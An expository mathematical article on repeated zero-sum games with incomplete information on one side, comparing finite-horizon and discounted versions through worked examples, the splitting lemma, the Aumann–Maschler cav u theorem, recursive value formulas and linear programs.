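# Discounted and finite-horizon repeated games with incomplete information

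## The game, the two ways of adding up payoffs, and the uninformed player's beliefs

A repeated game with incomplete information on one side is a mathematical model in which two opponents play the same game many times, but only one of them knows which game it is. Chance picks the game from a short list before play begins. The informed player can profit from knowing the choice, but the opponent observes the informed player's moves, so each profitable use of the information reveals some of it. Renault's encyclopedia article *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* mentions firms that do not know their rivals' production costs and traders who bargain over an asset whose final value is uncertain.

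How each player should behave depends on how the payoffs from many stages are combined into one total. The finite-horizon game averages them over a fixed number of stages. The discounted game continues forever and gives each stage less weight than the one before. The best achievable totals in the two games approach the same limit as the horizon grows or the discounting weakens. Before that limit, the totals differ, and the informed player reveals the secret at a different rate in each game.

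Robert Aumann, Michael Maschler and Richard Stearns built the theory between 1965 and 1968 under contract to the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. They were studying gradual disarmament. According to Aumann (1995), in *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information, vol 1*, neither side knew what an agreement was worth to it because neither knew the other's arsenal. The reports, dated 1966 to 1968, were hard to find, and Sorin, in a review also titled *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, recalls getting them only through a colleague. MIT Press published them as a book in 1995. Sorin regrets that the book omitted J. P. Mayberry's chapter on the discounted version, which was in the 1967 report.

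### A single matrix game and its value

A zero-sum matrix game is a table of numbers. One player picks a row, the other simultaneously picks a column, and the column player pays the row player the number in that cell. Either player may randomize, and a probability distribution over rows or columns is called a mixed action.

One payoff table has 1/2 in the top left and bottom right corners and zeros elsewhere. If the row player picks Top with probability x, the expected payoff is x/2 against Left and (1−x)/2 against Right. The smaller of these is largest at x = 1/2, where both equal 1/4, so the row player can guarantee 1/4. The column player can hold the expected payoff to 1/4 by playing Left and Right with equal probability. The most the row player can guarantee therefore equals the least to which the column player can hold the payoff, and this number, 1/4, is the value of the game. John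 von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 shows that every finite matrix game has a value.

### The rules of the repeated game

The repeated game has a finite set of states. Each state k has its own payoff matrix, and all the matrices are the same size. Before play begins, chance draws state k with prior probability p(k), and the state stays fixed throughout the game. The informed player, who chooses rows and wants a high payoff, learns the state. The uninformed player, who chooses columns and wants a low payoff, knows only the matrices and the prior. At every stage the players choose simultaneously, then both see the chosen row and column.

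The players are not told the payoff. The informed player can look it up in the matrix for the true state, but the uninformed player cannot, because the same row and column may give different payoffs in different states. Renault's trading example fits this rule well, since the traders learn the asset's value only when the game is over.

Renault's article also contains the example used here as Game A, which has two states, a and b, each with prior probability 1/2.

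| | State a, Left | State a, Right | State b, Left | State b, Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the uninformed player could observe payoffs, they would quickly learn the state, because the payoff from Top and Left is 1 in state a and 0 in state b.

The informed player's most obvious strategy is to play Top in state a and Bottom in state b, which earns 1/2 on average in the first stage but reveals the state. In that stage, the uninformed player loses 1 in state a and 0 in state b by playing Left, or 0 in state a and 1 in state b by playing Right. In every later stage, the uninformed player plays Right if the first move was Top and Left if it was Bottom, so the informed player earns nothing more.

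The informed player can instead ignore the secret. Acting the same way in both states amounts to playing the average of the two matrices, which is the table with 1/2 in two corners from the last subsection. Mixing Top and Bottom evenly then earns 1/4 at every stage. If there is only one stage, using the secret is better. Over two stages, both plans earn a total of 1/2, and over three or more, ignoring the secret earns more than revealing it at the start.

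### Averaging and discounting

Write g_t for the payoff at stage t and E for the expected value over the draw of the state and the players' lotteries. In the T-stage game the informed player's payoff is

E[ (g_1 + g_2 + … + g_T) / T ].

In the discounted game it is

E[ (1−δ)(g_1 + δg_2 + δ²g_3 + …) ],

where the discount factor δ lies between 0 and 1. Stage t has weight (1−δ)δ^(t−1), and a δ close to 1 means patience. The factor 1−δ in front makes the weights add up to one, as the T weights of 1/T do, so that both totals are on the scale of a single stage's payoff and one can compare them directly. With T = 10 every stage up to the tenth counts for 0.1. With δ = 0.9 the first stage also counts for 0.1, the tenth for about 0.039, and the stages after the tenth still hold about 35% of the weight.

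Notation differs between sources, which can mislead readers. Shaiderman (2025), in *On the Monotonicity and Rate of Convergence of the Markovian Persuasion Value*, uses δ as above. Renault gives stage t the weight λ(1−λ)^(t−1) and calls λ the discount factor, so his λ is 1−δ and his patient players have λ near 0. Laraki and Sorin, in *Advances in Zero-Sum Dynamic Games*, use λ in the same way, and call the plain average the Cesàro average and the discounted one the Abel average.

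Both games have a value, v_T for the T-stage game and v_δ for the discounted one. The T-stage game has a value because it is one large matrix game. Each row is a complete plan for the informed player, with an action for each state after each possible history, and each column is a complete plan for the uninformed player. There are finitely many of each, so the minimax theorem applies. The matrix grows very quickly with T. For Game A, it has 1,024 rows and 32 columns when T = 2, and about 4.4 trillion rows and 2.1 million columns when T = 3.

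The discounted game has infinitely many plans. Renault uses a minimax theorem that Maurice Sion published in 1958 and that covers such cases, but there is also an elementary argument. Gensbittel and Oliu-Barton (2014), in *Optimal strategies in repeated games with incomplete information*, allow any sequence of stage weights that adds up to one, and cut the game off at a stage after which little weight remains. For Game A with δ = 0.9, the stages after the 44th together weigh less than 0.01, and no payoff exceeds 1. The remaining 44-stage game is finite, so it has a value. In the full game, the payoff the informed player can guarantee and the level to which the uninformed player can hold the payoff are each within 0.01 of that value, so they differ by at most 0.02. A later cut makes this bound as small as one likes, so the two are equal.

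### A known end, and an end that never draws nearer

Discounting can represent a random stopping time instead of impatience. Suppose that the game stops with probability 1−δ after every stage. Play then reaches stage t with probability δ^(t−1), so the expected number of stages is 1/(1−δ) and the expected sum of payoffs is E[g_1 + δg_2 + δ²g_3 + …]. Dividing this sum by the expected number of stages gives the discounted payoff. Neyman and Sorin (2009), in *Repeated games with public uncertain duration process*, study repeated games of random length in general, always dividing the expected sum by the expected length. In their framework, the T-stage game is the case in which everyone knows the length beforehand. Shaiderman notes that the discounted payoff is also the expected payoff of the final stage, because stage t is the last one with probability (1−δ)δ^(t−1), which is its discounted weight.

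The equivalence holds only if the players learn nothing about the stopping time except that the game is still going. Neyman and Sorin point out that results change significantly when one player knows more than the other about how long the game will last.

The two criteria differ in how many stages a player can still expect. In a ten-stage game, nine stages remain after the first, eight after the second, and none after the tenth. In the game that stops with probability 0.1 after each stage, the players expect nine more stages after the current one, whether they are at stage 1 or stage 500.

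Game A shows how this affects the informed player's use of the secret. Suppose the player ignores the secret for a while and then uses it fully at some stage. That stage earns 1/2 instead of 1/4, and every later stage earns nothing instead of 1/4. In the ten-stage game, the best time to use it is the last stage, because there are no later stages to lose, and the average payoff is 0.275. With δ = 0.9, using it gains 1/4 once and loses 1/4 in each of an expected nine later stages. Waiting does not help, because the expected number of later stages is always nine. Using the secret fully at any stage is therefore worse than never using it, and the same is true for every δ above 1/2.

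A known end therefore gives the informed player an advantage that a random end of the same expected length does not. Laraki and Sorin note more generally that optimal behaviour may depend heavily on the exact T or δ, even though the values converge. In the discounted game with δ above 1/2, the informed player must partly reveal the state to get more than 1/4, by playing Top with somewhat higher probability in state a than in state b.

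### What the uninformed player believes

Partial disclosure calls for a measure of how much the opponent has learnt. The usual one is the uninformed player's belief, meaning the probability of each state given the actions so far and the informed player's strategy. It starts at the prior. Suppose the current belief is p, and the informed player's strategy at this stage is to choose row i with probability x(i|k) when the state is k. After row i appears, Bayes' rule gives the new belief

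p′(k) = p(k)·x(i|k) / P(i),

where P(i) is the overall probability of row i, the sum of p(k)·x(i|k) over all the states. The column does not enter, since the uninformed player chose it without knowing the state.

In Game A, suppose the informed player chooses Top with probability 3/4 in state a and 1/4 in state b. Top and Bottom are equally likely overall. After Top, the belief in state a is (1/2 × 3/4) / (1/2) = 3/4, and after Bottom it is (1/2 × 1/4) / (1/2) = 1/4. The expected payoff in this stage is 3/8 against either column, which is 1/8 more than from ignoring the state. If the informed player ignores the state from then on, the expected payoff in each later stage is the value of the averaged matrix at the new belief. That matrix has 3/4 in one corner, 1/4 in the opposite corner and zeros elsewhere, so its value is 3/16. Compared with full disclosure, the immediate gain is half as large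 (1/8 instead of 1/4), but the loss in each later stage is only a quarter as large (1/16 instead of 1/4).

On average the belief does not move at all. Each row i appears with probability P(i) and is followed by the belief p(k)·x(i|k)/P(i) in state k, so the expected new belief is

Σ_i P(i) · p(k)·x(i|k)/P(i) = p(k) · Σ_i x(i|k) = p(k),

because the probabilities of the rows in state k add up to one. A random sequence whose expected next value, given the past, equals its present value is a martingale, and beliefs about a fixed state always form one. One can check it on the second stage of the example. If the belief stands at 3/4 and the informed player uses the same lottery again, Top comes up with probability 5/8 and raises the belief to 9/10, while Bottom comes up with probability 3/8 and returns it to 1/2. The average, 9/16 + 3/16, is 3/4.

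The uninformed player would take this average over both possible states. If the state is a, the informed player knows this and expects the first belief to be 3/4 × 3/4 + 1/4 × 1/4 = 5/8, which is closer to the truth than 1/2.

The uninformed player needs x to apply Bayes' rule, but x is part of the informed player's plan, and the uninformed player sees only the rows. In Game A, a single Top leaves the belief at 1/2 if the informed player is ignoring the secret, moves it to 1 if Top was the agreed sign of state a, and moves it to 0 if the informed player has reversed the matching. The row alone does not distinguish these cases, and a bluffing opponent could exploit a wrong guess about the plan.

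When computing the value of a T-stage game, we can assume that the uninformed player knows the informed player's strategy. Sorin explains that, by the minimax theorem, the value is the same whether or not that strategy is known in advance. The informed player can always compute the uninformed player's belief, and Gensbittel and Oliu-Barton note that this makes it possible to build the informed player's optimal strategy stage by stage. In the middle of a game, the uninformed player may not know the informed player's strategy, and then cannot compute the belief. Castellon Koltun, Lehrer and Solan (2025), in *The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side*, construct a reply for the uninformed player that changes course whenever the belief has moved far enough, and they state that it works only against a strategy the uninformed player already knows.

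## Finding the value that both versions approach

The common limit of v_T and v_δ depends only on the payoff matrices and the prior, and one can find it without solving a repeated game. For each belief p, u(p) is the value of the average of the payoff matrices, weighted by p. This is what the informed player can guarantee per stage by ignoring the secret. The smallest concave function that lies on or above u is called the concavification of u, written cav u. The limit is the value of cav u at the prior.

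A function is concave if no straight line between two points of its graph rises above the graph. With two states, the belief is a single number between 0 and 1, and a string pulled tight over the graph of u from end to end traces cav u. In the examples below, p is the probability of state a.

### The curve u and its envelope in three games

In Game A, the averaged matrix has p in the top left corner, 1−p in the bottom right and zeros elsewhere. If the informed player picks Top with probability x, the payoff is xp against Left and (1−x)(1−p) against Right. These are equal at x = 1−p, so u(p) = p(1−p). This function is concave, so cav u equals u, and in the long run the informed player can do no better than ignore their private information. At the even prior, p = 1/2, the limit is 1/4.

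Renault also gives a game in which the opposite holds. In state a the only nonzero payoff is −1 at Bottom and Right, and in state b it is −1 at Top and Left. Now u(p) = −p(1−p), which is negative for 0 < p < 1, and the smallest concave function above it is 0 everywhere. The informed player gets 0 by playing Top in state a and Bottom in state b at every stage. The first move reveals the state, but this doesn't lower the informed player's payoff.

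Game B comes from the game theorist Shmuel Zamir.

| | State a, Left | State a, Right | State b, Left | State b, Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 3 | −1 | 2 | −2 |
| Bottom | −3 | 1 | −2 | 2 |

The top row of the averaged matrix is 2+p and p−2, and the bottom row is the same with the signs reversed. The informed player therefore earns 0 against either column by mixing the rows evenly, and the uninformed player holds the payoff to 0 by playing Left with probability (2−p)/4. So u(p) = 0 for every p, and cav u is also 0. The informed player can still benefit from knowing the state in a short game. With one stage and an even prior, playing Top in state a and Bottom in state b earns 1/2 against either column. This advantage is entirely a gap between the one-stage value and cav u, and it disappears as the game grows longer.

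Game C, also in Renault's article, has three columns.

| | State a, Left | State a, Middle | State a, Right | State b, Left | State b, Middle | State b, Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

Left gives 4p on average and Middle gives 4(1−p), whichever row the informed player picks. The row matters only against Right, where Top gives 4p−2 and Bottom gives 2−4p. The better row gives |4p−2|, so u(p) is the smallest of 4p, 4(1−p) and |4p−2|.

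| Belief p | 0 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 1/2 | 5/8 | 3/4 | 7/8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u(p) | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| cav u(p) | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |

The graph of u is shaped like an M, and cav u runs straight across the dip in the middle. At the even prior, the informed player earns u(1/2) = 0 by ignoring the secret. Revealing it completely also earns 0, because the belief moves to 0 or 1, where u is 0. But cav u(1/2) = 1, so if the procedure is right, the informed player has to reveal part of the secret.

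### Splitting the belief

The belief is a martingale, so the beliefs that the informed player's signals produce must average back to the prior. Aumann and Maschler's splitting lemma gives the converse, that the informed player can produce any collection of beliefs that averages back to the prior.

Suppose that the prior is a weighted average of beliefs p_1, …, p_n, so that p = λ_1p_1 + … + λ_np_n with positive weights that add up to one. Then the informed player can send one of n signals in such a way that signal s appears with probability λ_s and moves the belief to p_s. In state k, the player sends signal s with probability

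x(s|k) = λ_s · p_s(k) / p(k).

For a given state k, the probabilities x(s|k) sum to Σ_s λ_s p_s(k) / p(k) = p(k)/p(k) = 1, so they form a lottery. Signal s has total probability Σ_k p(k)·x(s|k) = λ_s Σ_k p_s(k) = λ_s. By Bayes' rule, the belief in state k after signal s is p(k)·x(s|k)/λ_s = p_s(k). A state with p(k) = 0 never occurs, so the player may do anything there.

If the prior in Game C is 0.6 instead of 1/2, and the informed player wants to move the belief to 3/4 or 1/4, these beliefs must occur with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, since 0.7 × 3/4 + 0.3 × 1/4 = 0.6. The signal that leads to 3/4 then has probability 0.7 × 0.75 / 0.6 = 0.875 in state a and 0.7 × 0.25 / 0.4 = 0.4375 in state b.

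By the lemma, the informed player can split the prior into p_1, …, p_n with probabilities λ_1, …, λ_n. If the player then ignores whatever part of the secret remains hidden, the payoff per stage is λ_1u(p_1) + … + λ_nu(p_n). With two signals, this is the height, at the prior, of the straight line between two points on the graph of u. The highest payoff from any split is cav u(p), the height of the string at the prior. With two states, two signals are always enough to reach it, because the string at any point either touches the graph or runs straight between two points where it touches.

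### Partial revelation in Game C

At the even prior, the best split puts weight 1/2 on each of the beliefs 3/4 and 1/4. The formula gives the same lottery that produced these two beliefs in Game A. The informed player can signal through the choice of row, without a separate channel. Before the first stage, the player draws Top with probability 3/4 in state a and 1/4 in state b, and otherwise draws Bottom. The player then plays that row at every stage.

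After Top, the belief in state a is 3/4. At that belief, the averaged matrix has payoffs 3, 1 and 1 in the top row and 3, 1 and −1 in the bottom row, so Top is the better row and earns at least 1. After Bottom, the belief is 1/4, the bottom row has payoffs 1, 3 and 1, and Bottom also earns at least 1. The expected payoff is therefore at least 1 at every stage, including the first, when the uninformed player has not yet seen a row. At that stage the expected payoff is 2 against Left or Middle and 1 against Right.

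When the state is a, the informed player draws Bottom a quarter of the time. If the uninformed player answers with Right, the informed player loses 2 at every stage by keeping Bottom, although Top would win 2. Switching to Top would make the row depend on the state again and push the belief towards certainty, where u falls back to 0. The guarantee of 1 is an average over both states and both draws, so it holds only if the informed player also keeps the row after an unlucky draw.

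The signal must also have the right accuracy. A signal that matches the state with probability 5/8 moves the belief to 5/8 or 3/8 and yields a payoff of 1/2 per stage from then on. An accuracy of 7/8 also yields 1/2, and a fully accurate signal yields 0.

### Why the informed player always gets at least cav u

The same plan works in every game of this kind. The informed player chooses a split of the prior that reaches cav u(p) and privately draws a signal s with the probabilities in the lemma. At each stage, the player then draws an action independently from the same optimal mixed action for the averaged matrix at p_s.

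Fix any strategy of the uninformed player and any stage t. Given the signal s, the informed player's choice of rows does not depend on the state, so the probability of each state k is still p_s(k) after the moves before stage t. Given s and those moves, the expected payoff at stage t is the payoff in the averaged matrix at p_s, where the informed player plays optimally, so it is at least u(p_s). Averaged over the signals, the expected payoff at stage t is at least λ_1u(p_1) + … + λ_nu(p_n) = cav u(p).

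This bound holds at each stage separately, so it holds however the stages are weighted. Hence v_T(p) ≥ cav u(p) for every T, and v_δ(p) ≥ cav u(p) for every δ. The bound would hold even if the uninformed player learnt s immediately, since the argument allows for any reply to s.

A shorter proof, which does not produce a strategy, uses the concavity of the value. Against any fixed strategy of the uninformed player, the informed player's best payoff is the average, with weights p(k), of the best payoffs in the separate states, so it is linear in the prior. As Renault points out for v_T, the value at each prior is the lowest of these linear functions, which makes it concave. The same reasoning applies to v_δ. Both values are at least u because the informed player can ignore the secret, and a concave function that is at least u is also at least cav u.

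### The Aumann–Maschler theorem

Aumann and Maschler proved that, for every prior p, the informed player cannot guarantee more than cav u(p) in the limit. Both v_T(p), as T grows, and v_δ(p), as δ approaches 1, converge to cav u(p), which is also the uniform value of the game.

The proof still needs an upper bound. The intuition, as in *Solving Two-State Markov Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (2019), is that beliefs converge, so the informed player eventually stops revealing information and the stage payoff approaches u at the final belief. The average of u over all final beliefs cannot exceed cav u(p).

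The T-stage value v_T and the discounted value v_δ approach the same limit, which Rosenberg and Sorin explain with a single formula in *An Operator Approach to Zero-Sum Repeated Games*. Let Φ(α, f) be the value of a one-stage game in which the present payoff has weight α and the future, worth f at the new belief, has weight 1−α. Then v_T = Φ(1/T, v_{T−1}) and v_δ = Φ(1−δ, v_δ), so α is small when the horizon is long or the players are patient. Setting α to 0 does not determine the limit, because Φ(0, f) = f for every continuous concave f. When the present payoff has no weight, the informed player can preserve f by revealing nothing and cannot raise it by revealing something. The limit therefore depends on how Φ changes as α increases from 0, which is the same for both games.

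In the T-stage game, α rises from 1/T at the first stage to 1 at the last. This does not change the limit, because the last N stages together have only N/T of the total weight.

### What the uniform value adds

A player who does not know T or δ cannot tell how to play from convergence alone, because the optimal strategy can depend heavily on both. Renault (2019), in *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games*, asks whether the players have nearly optimal strategies that do not depend on the exact horizon or discount factor. A game has a uniform value v if, for every ε > 0, there are a T_0 and a single strategy for each player such that, in every T-stage game with T ≥ T_0, the informed player's strategy earns at least v−ε against any opponent and the uninformed player's strategy holds any opponent to at most v+ε.

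This definition uses only averages, but the same strategies also work in every sufficiently patient discounted game, which *Acyclic Gambling Games* (2017) describes as a known result. A decomposition in Neyman (2026), in *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games*, explains why. Any stage weights w_1 ≥ w_2 ≥ … that add up to one are a mixture of plain averages, in which the n-stage average has weight n(w_n − w_{n+1}). For the discounted payoff, this weight is n(1−δ)²δ^(n−1). If a strategy works in every game of ten stages or more, its guarantee barely weakens at δ = 0.99, because averages over fewer than ten stages make up only about 0.4% of the mixture. At δ = 0.9 they make up about 26%, and the guarantee may weaken considerably.

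The Big Match, which David Gillette introduced in 1957, lies outside this family but shows why proving that a uniform value exists takes more than showing that the values converge. Neither player has private information. If the row player picks Top, the payoff at that stage and all later ones is 1 if the column player picks Left at that stage and 0 if Right. Bottom pays 0 against Left and 1 against Right, and play continues. Every T-stage value and every discounted value equals 1/2, so convergence is trivial. But the row player's optimal strategy in the discounted game is to pick Top with probability (1−δ)/(2−δ) at each stage, which is 1/11 for δ = 0.9 and 1/101 for δ = 0.99. A player who uses 1/11 when δ is 0.99 can guarantee only 1/11. According to Renault's tutorial, no rule that ignores the opponent's past moves can guarantee a positive payoff in all long games. David Blackwell and Thomas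 Ferguson showed in 1968 that the row player can still get as close to 1/2 as desired by picking Top more often after the opponent has played Left a lot.

With a fixed state and one informed player, the informed player's splitting strategy guarantees cav u at every stage, so it works from T_0 = 1 with no error. The uninformed player's task is much harder, because it requires a single strategy that works without knowledge of the belief.

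According to Castellon Koltun and colleagues, Aumann and Maschler valued such strategies as rules of thumb for players who do not know how long the game will last or find it too cumbersome to take the length into account. But in the ten-stage version of Game A, the splitting strategy never uses the secret, and using it at the last stage would add 0.025 to the average.

Neyman also states, without proof, that each player in these games has a single strategy that is nearly optimal for all nonincreasing stage weights close enough to any given nonincreasing weights, patient or not. The strategy may depend on the given weights. The theorem he proves for stochastic games does not cover this case, because both players observe the state in those games.

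### Long-run payoffs that are not averages

An investor may care about how much profits fluctuate, or a research team about whether the frequency of breakthroughs passes a threshold. Neither objective is an average of stage payoffs. Castellon Koltun and colleagues extend part of the theorem to such payoffs, provided they are tail measurable, which means that changing the moves at finitely many stages never changes the payoff. The long-run average is tail measurable, but the discounted payoff and the T-stage average depend on the early stages, so the extension does not apply to v_T or v_δ.

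For tail-measurable payoffs, they prove that the maxmin value, the most the informed player can guarantee, equals cav u, where u(p) is now the value of the whole infinite game in which neither player knows the state. As before, the informed player can do all the revealing at the start. The result does not extend to the minmax value, the lowest level to which the uninformed player can hold the payoff with a strategy fixed in advance, which can differ from the maxmin value.

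Their counterexample has two equally likely states, and the players take turns choosing left or right. If the uninformed player chooses left infinitely often, the payoff is −1 in the first state and 2 in the second. If only the informed player does so, it is −2 and 1. Otherwise it is 0 in both. The informed player can guarantee only cav u(1/2) = 1/4, but can get arbitrarily close to 1/2 against any known strategy. In the first state, the informed player always chooses right. In the second, the informed player also starts with right, and waits until the moves show, almost certainly, whether the opponent would choose left infinitely often if this continued. If so, the informed player stays with right, and the payoffs in the two states are −1 and 2. If not, the informed player switches to left, and the payoffs are 0 and at least 1. Both pairs average at least 1/2, so the uninformed player cannot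 hold the payoff to 1/4, and the game has no value.

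## Computing the exact value for a given horizon or discount factor

The concavification gives the value that both games approach in the limit, but the value of a three-stage game, or of one with δ = 0.2, can differ from it. In principle, v_T can be computed by solving one large matrix game, but for Game A that matrix has trillions of rows at T = 3. It is much easier to separate the first stage from the rest and use the belief to summarize what the first stage revealed.

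### Separating the first stage

Consider a game of T+1 stages that starts at belief p. The first stage has weight 1/(T+1), and the other T stages share the remaining T/(T+1). If the informed player uses the lottery x(i|k) at the first stage, row i appears with probability P(i) and moves the belief to some p_i. What remains is a T-stage game with prior p_i, whose value is v_T(p_i). The first column does not affect the belief, so the uninformed player can choose it purely to keep the first payoff low. Write g(p, x) for the expected first-stage payoff when the uninformed player picks the best column against x. Then

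v_(T+1)(p) = max over x of [ (1/(T+1))·g(p, x) + (T/(T+1))·Σ_i P(i)·v_T(p_i) ].

In the discounted game the first stage has weight 1−δ. The remaining stages have weight δ, and together they form the same discounted game with a new prior, so

v_δ(p) = max over x of [ (1−δ)·g(p, x) + δ·Σ_i P(i)·v_δ(p_i) ].

The informed player can guarantee the right-hand side by using the best x and then playing optimally from p_i. An uninformed player who knows x can hold the payoff to the same amount by playing the best column and then an optimal strategy for the remaining game. By the minimax theorem, the value is the same whether or not the uninformed player knows the informed player's plan, so both formulas are exact. Laraki and Sorin credit them to Aumann and Maschler. The pattern comes from Lloyd Shapley's earlier recursion for stochastic games, in which the state changes from stage to stage and both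 players see it.

The T-stage formula starts from v_0 = 0 and gives a new function for each horizon, so computing v_100 requires computing v_1 through v_99 first. In the T-stage game, the informed player's optimal lottery depends on the belief and the number of stages left. In the discounted formula, the same unknown function appears on both sides, and the optimal lottery depends only on the belief.

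The discounted formula has only one solution. If two functions differ by at most d, inserting them into the right-hand side gives results that differ by at most δd. Inserting a solution gives back the same function, so the largest difference between two solutions is at most δ times itself. Since δ < 1, that difference must be zero.

### Game A as the choice of one number

In Game A the lottery x reduces to a single number, the expected stage payoff, which from here on is what x stands for. To earn x against Left, the informed player plays Top in state a with probability x/p. To earn x against Right, the player plays Bottom in state b with probability x/(1−p). Top then has total probability x + (1−p−x) = 1−p, and Bottom has probability p. By Bayes' rule the belief in state a is x/(1−p) after Top and 1−x/p after Bottom. Hence

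v_δ(p) = max over x ≤ min(p, 1−p) of (1−δ)x + δ[ (1−p)·v_δ(x/(1−p)) + p·v_δ(1−x/p) ],

and the T-stage formula is the same with weights 1/(T+1) and T/(T+1).

This assumes the informed player earns the same amount against both columns. Earning different amounts never helps, because only the smaller amount counts. If it is below p(1−p), the player does better by ignoring the secret, since that earns p(1−p) and reveals nothing. Otherwise the player can lower the larger amount to match the smaller one by using the secret less in one state. This weakens the signal, which cannot reduce the expected value of the later stages because the value is concave.

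### One to four stages by hand

With only one stage, there are no later payoffs to consider, so x is as large as possible and v_1(p) = min(p, 1−p), which equals 1/2 at p = 1/2.

Exchanging the states, the rows and the columns turns Game A into itself, so v(p) = v(1−p). At p = 1/2 the two possible new beliefs, 2x and 1−2x, therefore have the same value, and the formula becomes

v_(T+1)(1/2) = max over x ≤ 1/2 of [ x + T·v_T(2x) ] / (T+1).

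For two stages, x + min(2x, 1−2x) rises until x = 1/4 and then falls. Its maximum is 3/4, so v_2(1/2) = 3/8. The informed player earns x = 1/4 by ignoring the secret, so the best plan is to ignore it in the first stage and use it fully in the second.

For three stages we need v_2 at other beliefs. The same calculation at a general p gives

v_2(p) = the smallest of p, (1+p)/4, (2−p)/4 and 1−p.

The total x + 2·v_2(2x) equals 1 when 2x lies between 1/2 and 2/3, because 2·v_2(2x) = 1 − x there. The total is lower for every other x, so v_3(1/2) = 1/3. Any x from 1/4 to 1/3 is optimal, so the informed player does equally well by ignoring the secret at the first stage or by moving the belief as far as 2/3.

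This indifference disappears with four stages. The function v_3 is flat at 1/3 for beliefs between 3/7 and 4/7 and has slope −7/18 just beyond 4/7. The best choice is therefore 2x = 4/7, which gives v_4(1/2) = (2/7 + 1)/4 = 9/28 ≈ 0.321. The informed player should reveal a little from the start, playing Top with probability 4/7 in state a and 3/7 in state b.

The table compares these values with two discounted ones, whose formula follows below, and with the limit.

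| Prior p | 1/4 | 1/3 | 2/5 | 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v_1 | 0.250 | 0.333 | 0.400 | 0.500 |
| v_2 | 0.250 | 0.333 | 0.350 | 0.375 |
| v_3 | 0.250 | 0.296 | 0.322 | 0.333 |
| v_δ, δ = 1/3 | 0.241 | 0.296 | 0.326 | 0.333 |
| v_δ, δ = 0.2 | 0.248 | 0.320 | 0.358 | 0.400 |
| cav u | 0.188 | 0.222 | 0.240 | 0.250 |

At p = 1/4, the one-, two- and three-stage games all have value 1/4. State a is rare enough that the informed player can earn p at every stage by always playing Top in state a and bluffing with Top often enough in state b. While only Top has been played, the belief in state a rises from 1/4 to 1/3, then 1/2, then 1, so this strategy works for three stages. In general, v_T(p) = p for every p up to 1/(T+1).

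The discount factor 1/3 reproduces the three-stage value exactly at the priors 1/3 and 1/2, but not at 1/4 or 2/5.

### Linear programs for a fixed horizon

A computer can find v_T by solving a single linear program (maximizing a linear expression under linear constraints) instead of working through the recursion. Let r_k(h) be the probability that the state is k and the informed player plays the sequence of rows h. Before play starts, r_k equals the prior p(k). After every sequence h, the numbers r_k(h, i) for the possible next rows i must add up to r_k(h).

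The program also has a variable z(h) for every sequence h shorter than T, equal to the expected payoff at the next stage given h, multiplied by the probability of h. For every column j, z(h) is at most Σ_k Σ_i r_k(h, i)·G_k(i, j), where G_k is the payoff matrix in state k. The value v_T(p) is the maximum sum of the z(h), divided by T. The sequences need not include columns, because the belief does not depend on them.

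For Game A this program has 5·2^T − 5 variables, so each further stage still roughly doubles its size. It has 15 variables for two stages, 35 for three, 5,115 for ten, about 5.2 million for twenty and about 5.4 billion for thirty.

Ghimire, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Fast Strategy Solving for the Informed Player*, face the same growth in games where two players steer a moving system, such as a drone and its attacker, and only one of them knows the payoffs. The possible actions form a continuum, so a tree with a branch for every action would be infinite. They use an earlier result that the informed player never needs more branches at a point than there are possible payoffs. Their program searches for the best signals by gradient descent and computes the best steering exactly for each candidate set of signals. It solves a ten-step game in about a tenth of a second. With two possible payoffs, a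 ten-step tree has 1,024 paths, and each further step doubles that number.

The function v_T is concave and piecewise linear in the prior, because the prior enters the linear program only through the starting numbers p(k), and the optimum of a linear program depends on such numbers in this way. Renault refers to a 1980 paper by Jean-Pierre Ponssard and Sylvain Sorin for a more general result. In Game A, v_1 has two linear pieces, v_2 has four and v_3 has seven.

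Each straight piece corresponds to a plan of the uninformed player. For the piece (1+p)/4 of v_2, the uninformed player chooses Left or Right with equal probability at the first stage, does the same at the second stage after Top, and chooses Left after Bottom. Whatever the informed player does, the average payoff is at most 1/2 in state a and 1/4 in state b, so the expected payoff is at most p/2 + (1−p)/4 = (1+p)/4.

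### Discount factors up to 1/3

The discounted value of Game A also has an exact formula when δ is small. Since no stage can earn more than min(p, 1−p) on average, v_δ lies between 0 and min(p, 1−p), and as it is concave, its slope stays between −1 and 1. Raising x by a small amount therefore gains 1−δ times that amount now and costs at most 2δ times it later, so for δ up to 1/3 the best x is the largest one. For p up to 1/2 this is x = p. Bottom then reveals state b, after which the informed player earns nothing, and the formula shortens to

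v_δ(p) = (1−δ)p + δ(1−p)·v_δ(p/(1−p)).

If p = 1/n, the next belief p/(1−p) is 1/(n−1). Multiplying the formula by n gives

n·v_δ(1/n) = (1−δ) + δ·(n−1)·v_δ(1/(n−1)).

Starting from v_δ(1) = 0, this yields

v_δ(1/n) = (1−δ^(n−1)) / n.

The informed player earns 1/n on average at each of the first n−1 stages, whose weights add up to 1−δ^(n−1), and nothing afterwards. For δ = 0.2, v_δ(1/2) = 0.4 and v_δ(1/3) = 0.32. The value at 1/n falls as δ rises. Shaiderman notes that Sorin proved that discounted values never rise with δ in any game of this kind, which gives a quick test for errors in a program that computes them.

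Other fractions need a few more steps. From p = 2/5 the next belief is 2/3, which has the same value as 1/3, so

v_δ(2/5) = (1−δ)·2/5 + δ·(3/5)·(1−δ²)/3 = (2−δ−δ³)/5.

### A kink at every rational prior

The formula is simple, but J. P. Mayberry proved in 1967 that for δ strictly between 0 and 1/3 the discounted value of Game A has no derivative at any rational p. The 1995 book left out Mayberry's chapter, and Renault states the theorem without proof, but the theorem follows from the short formula.

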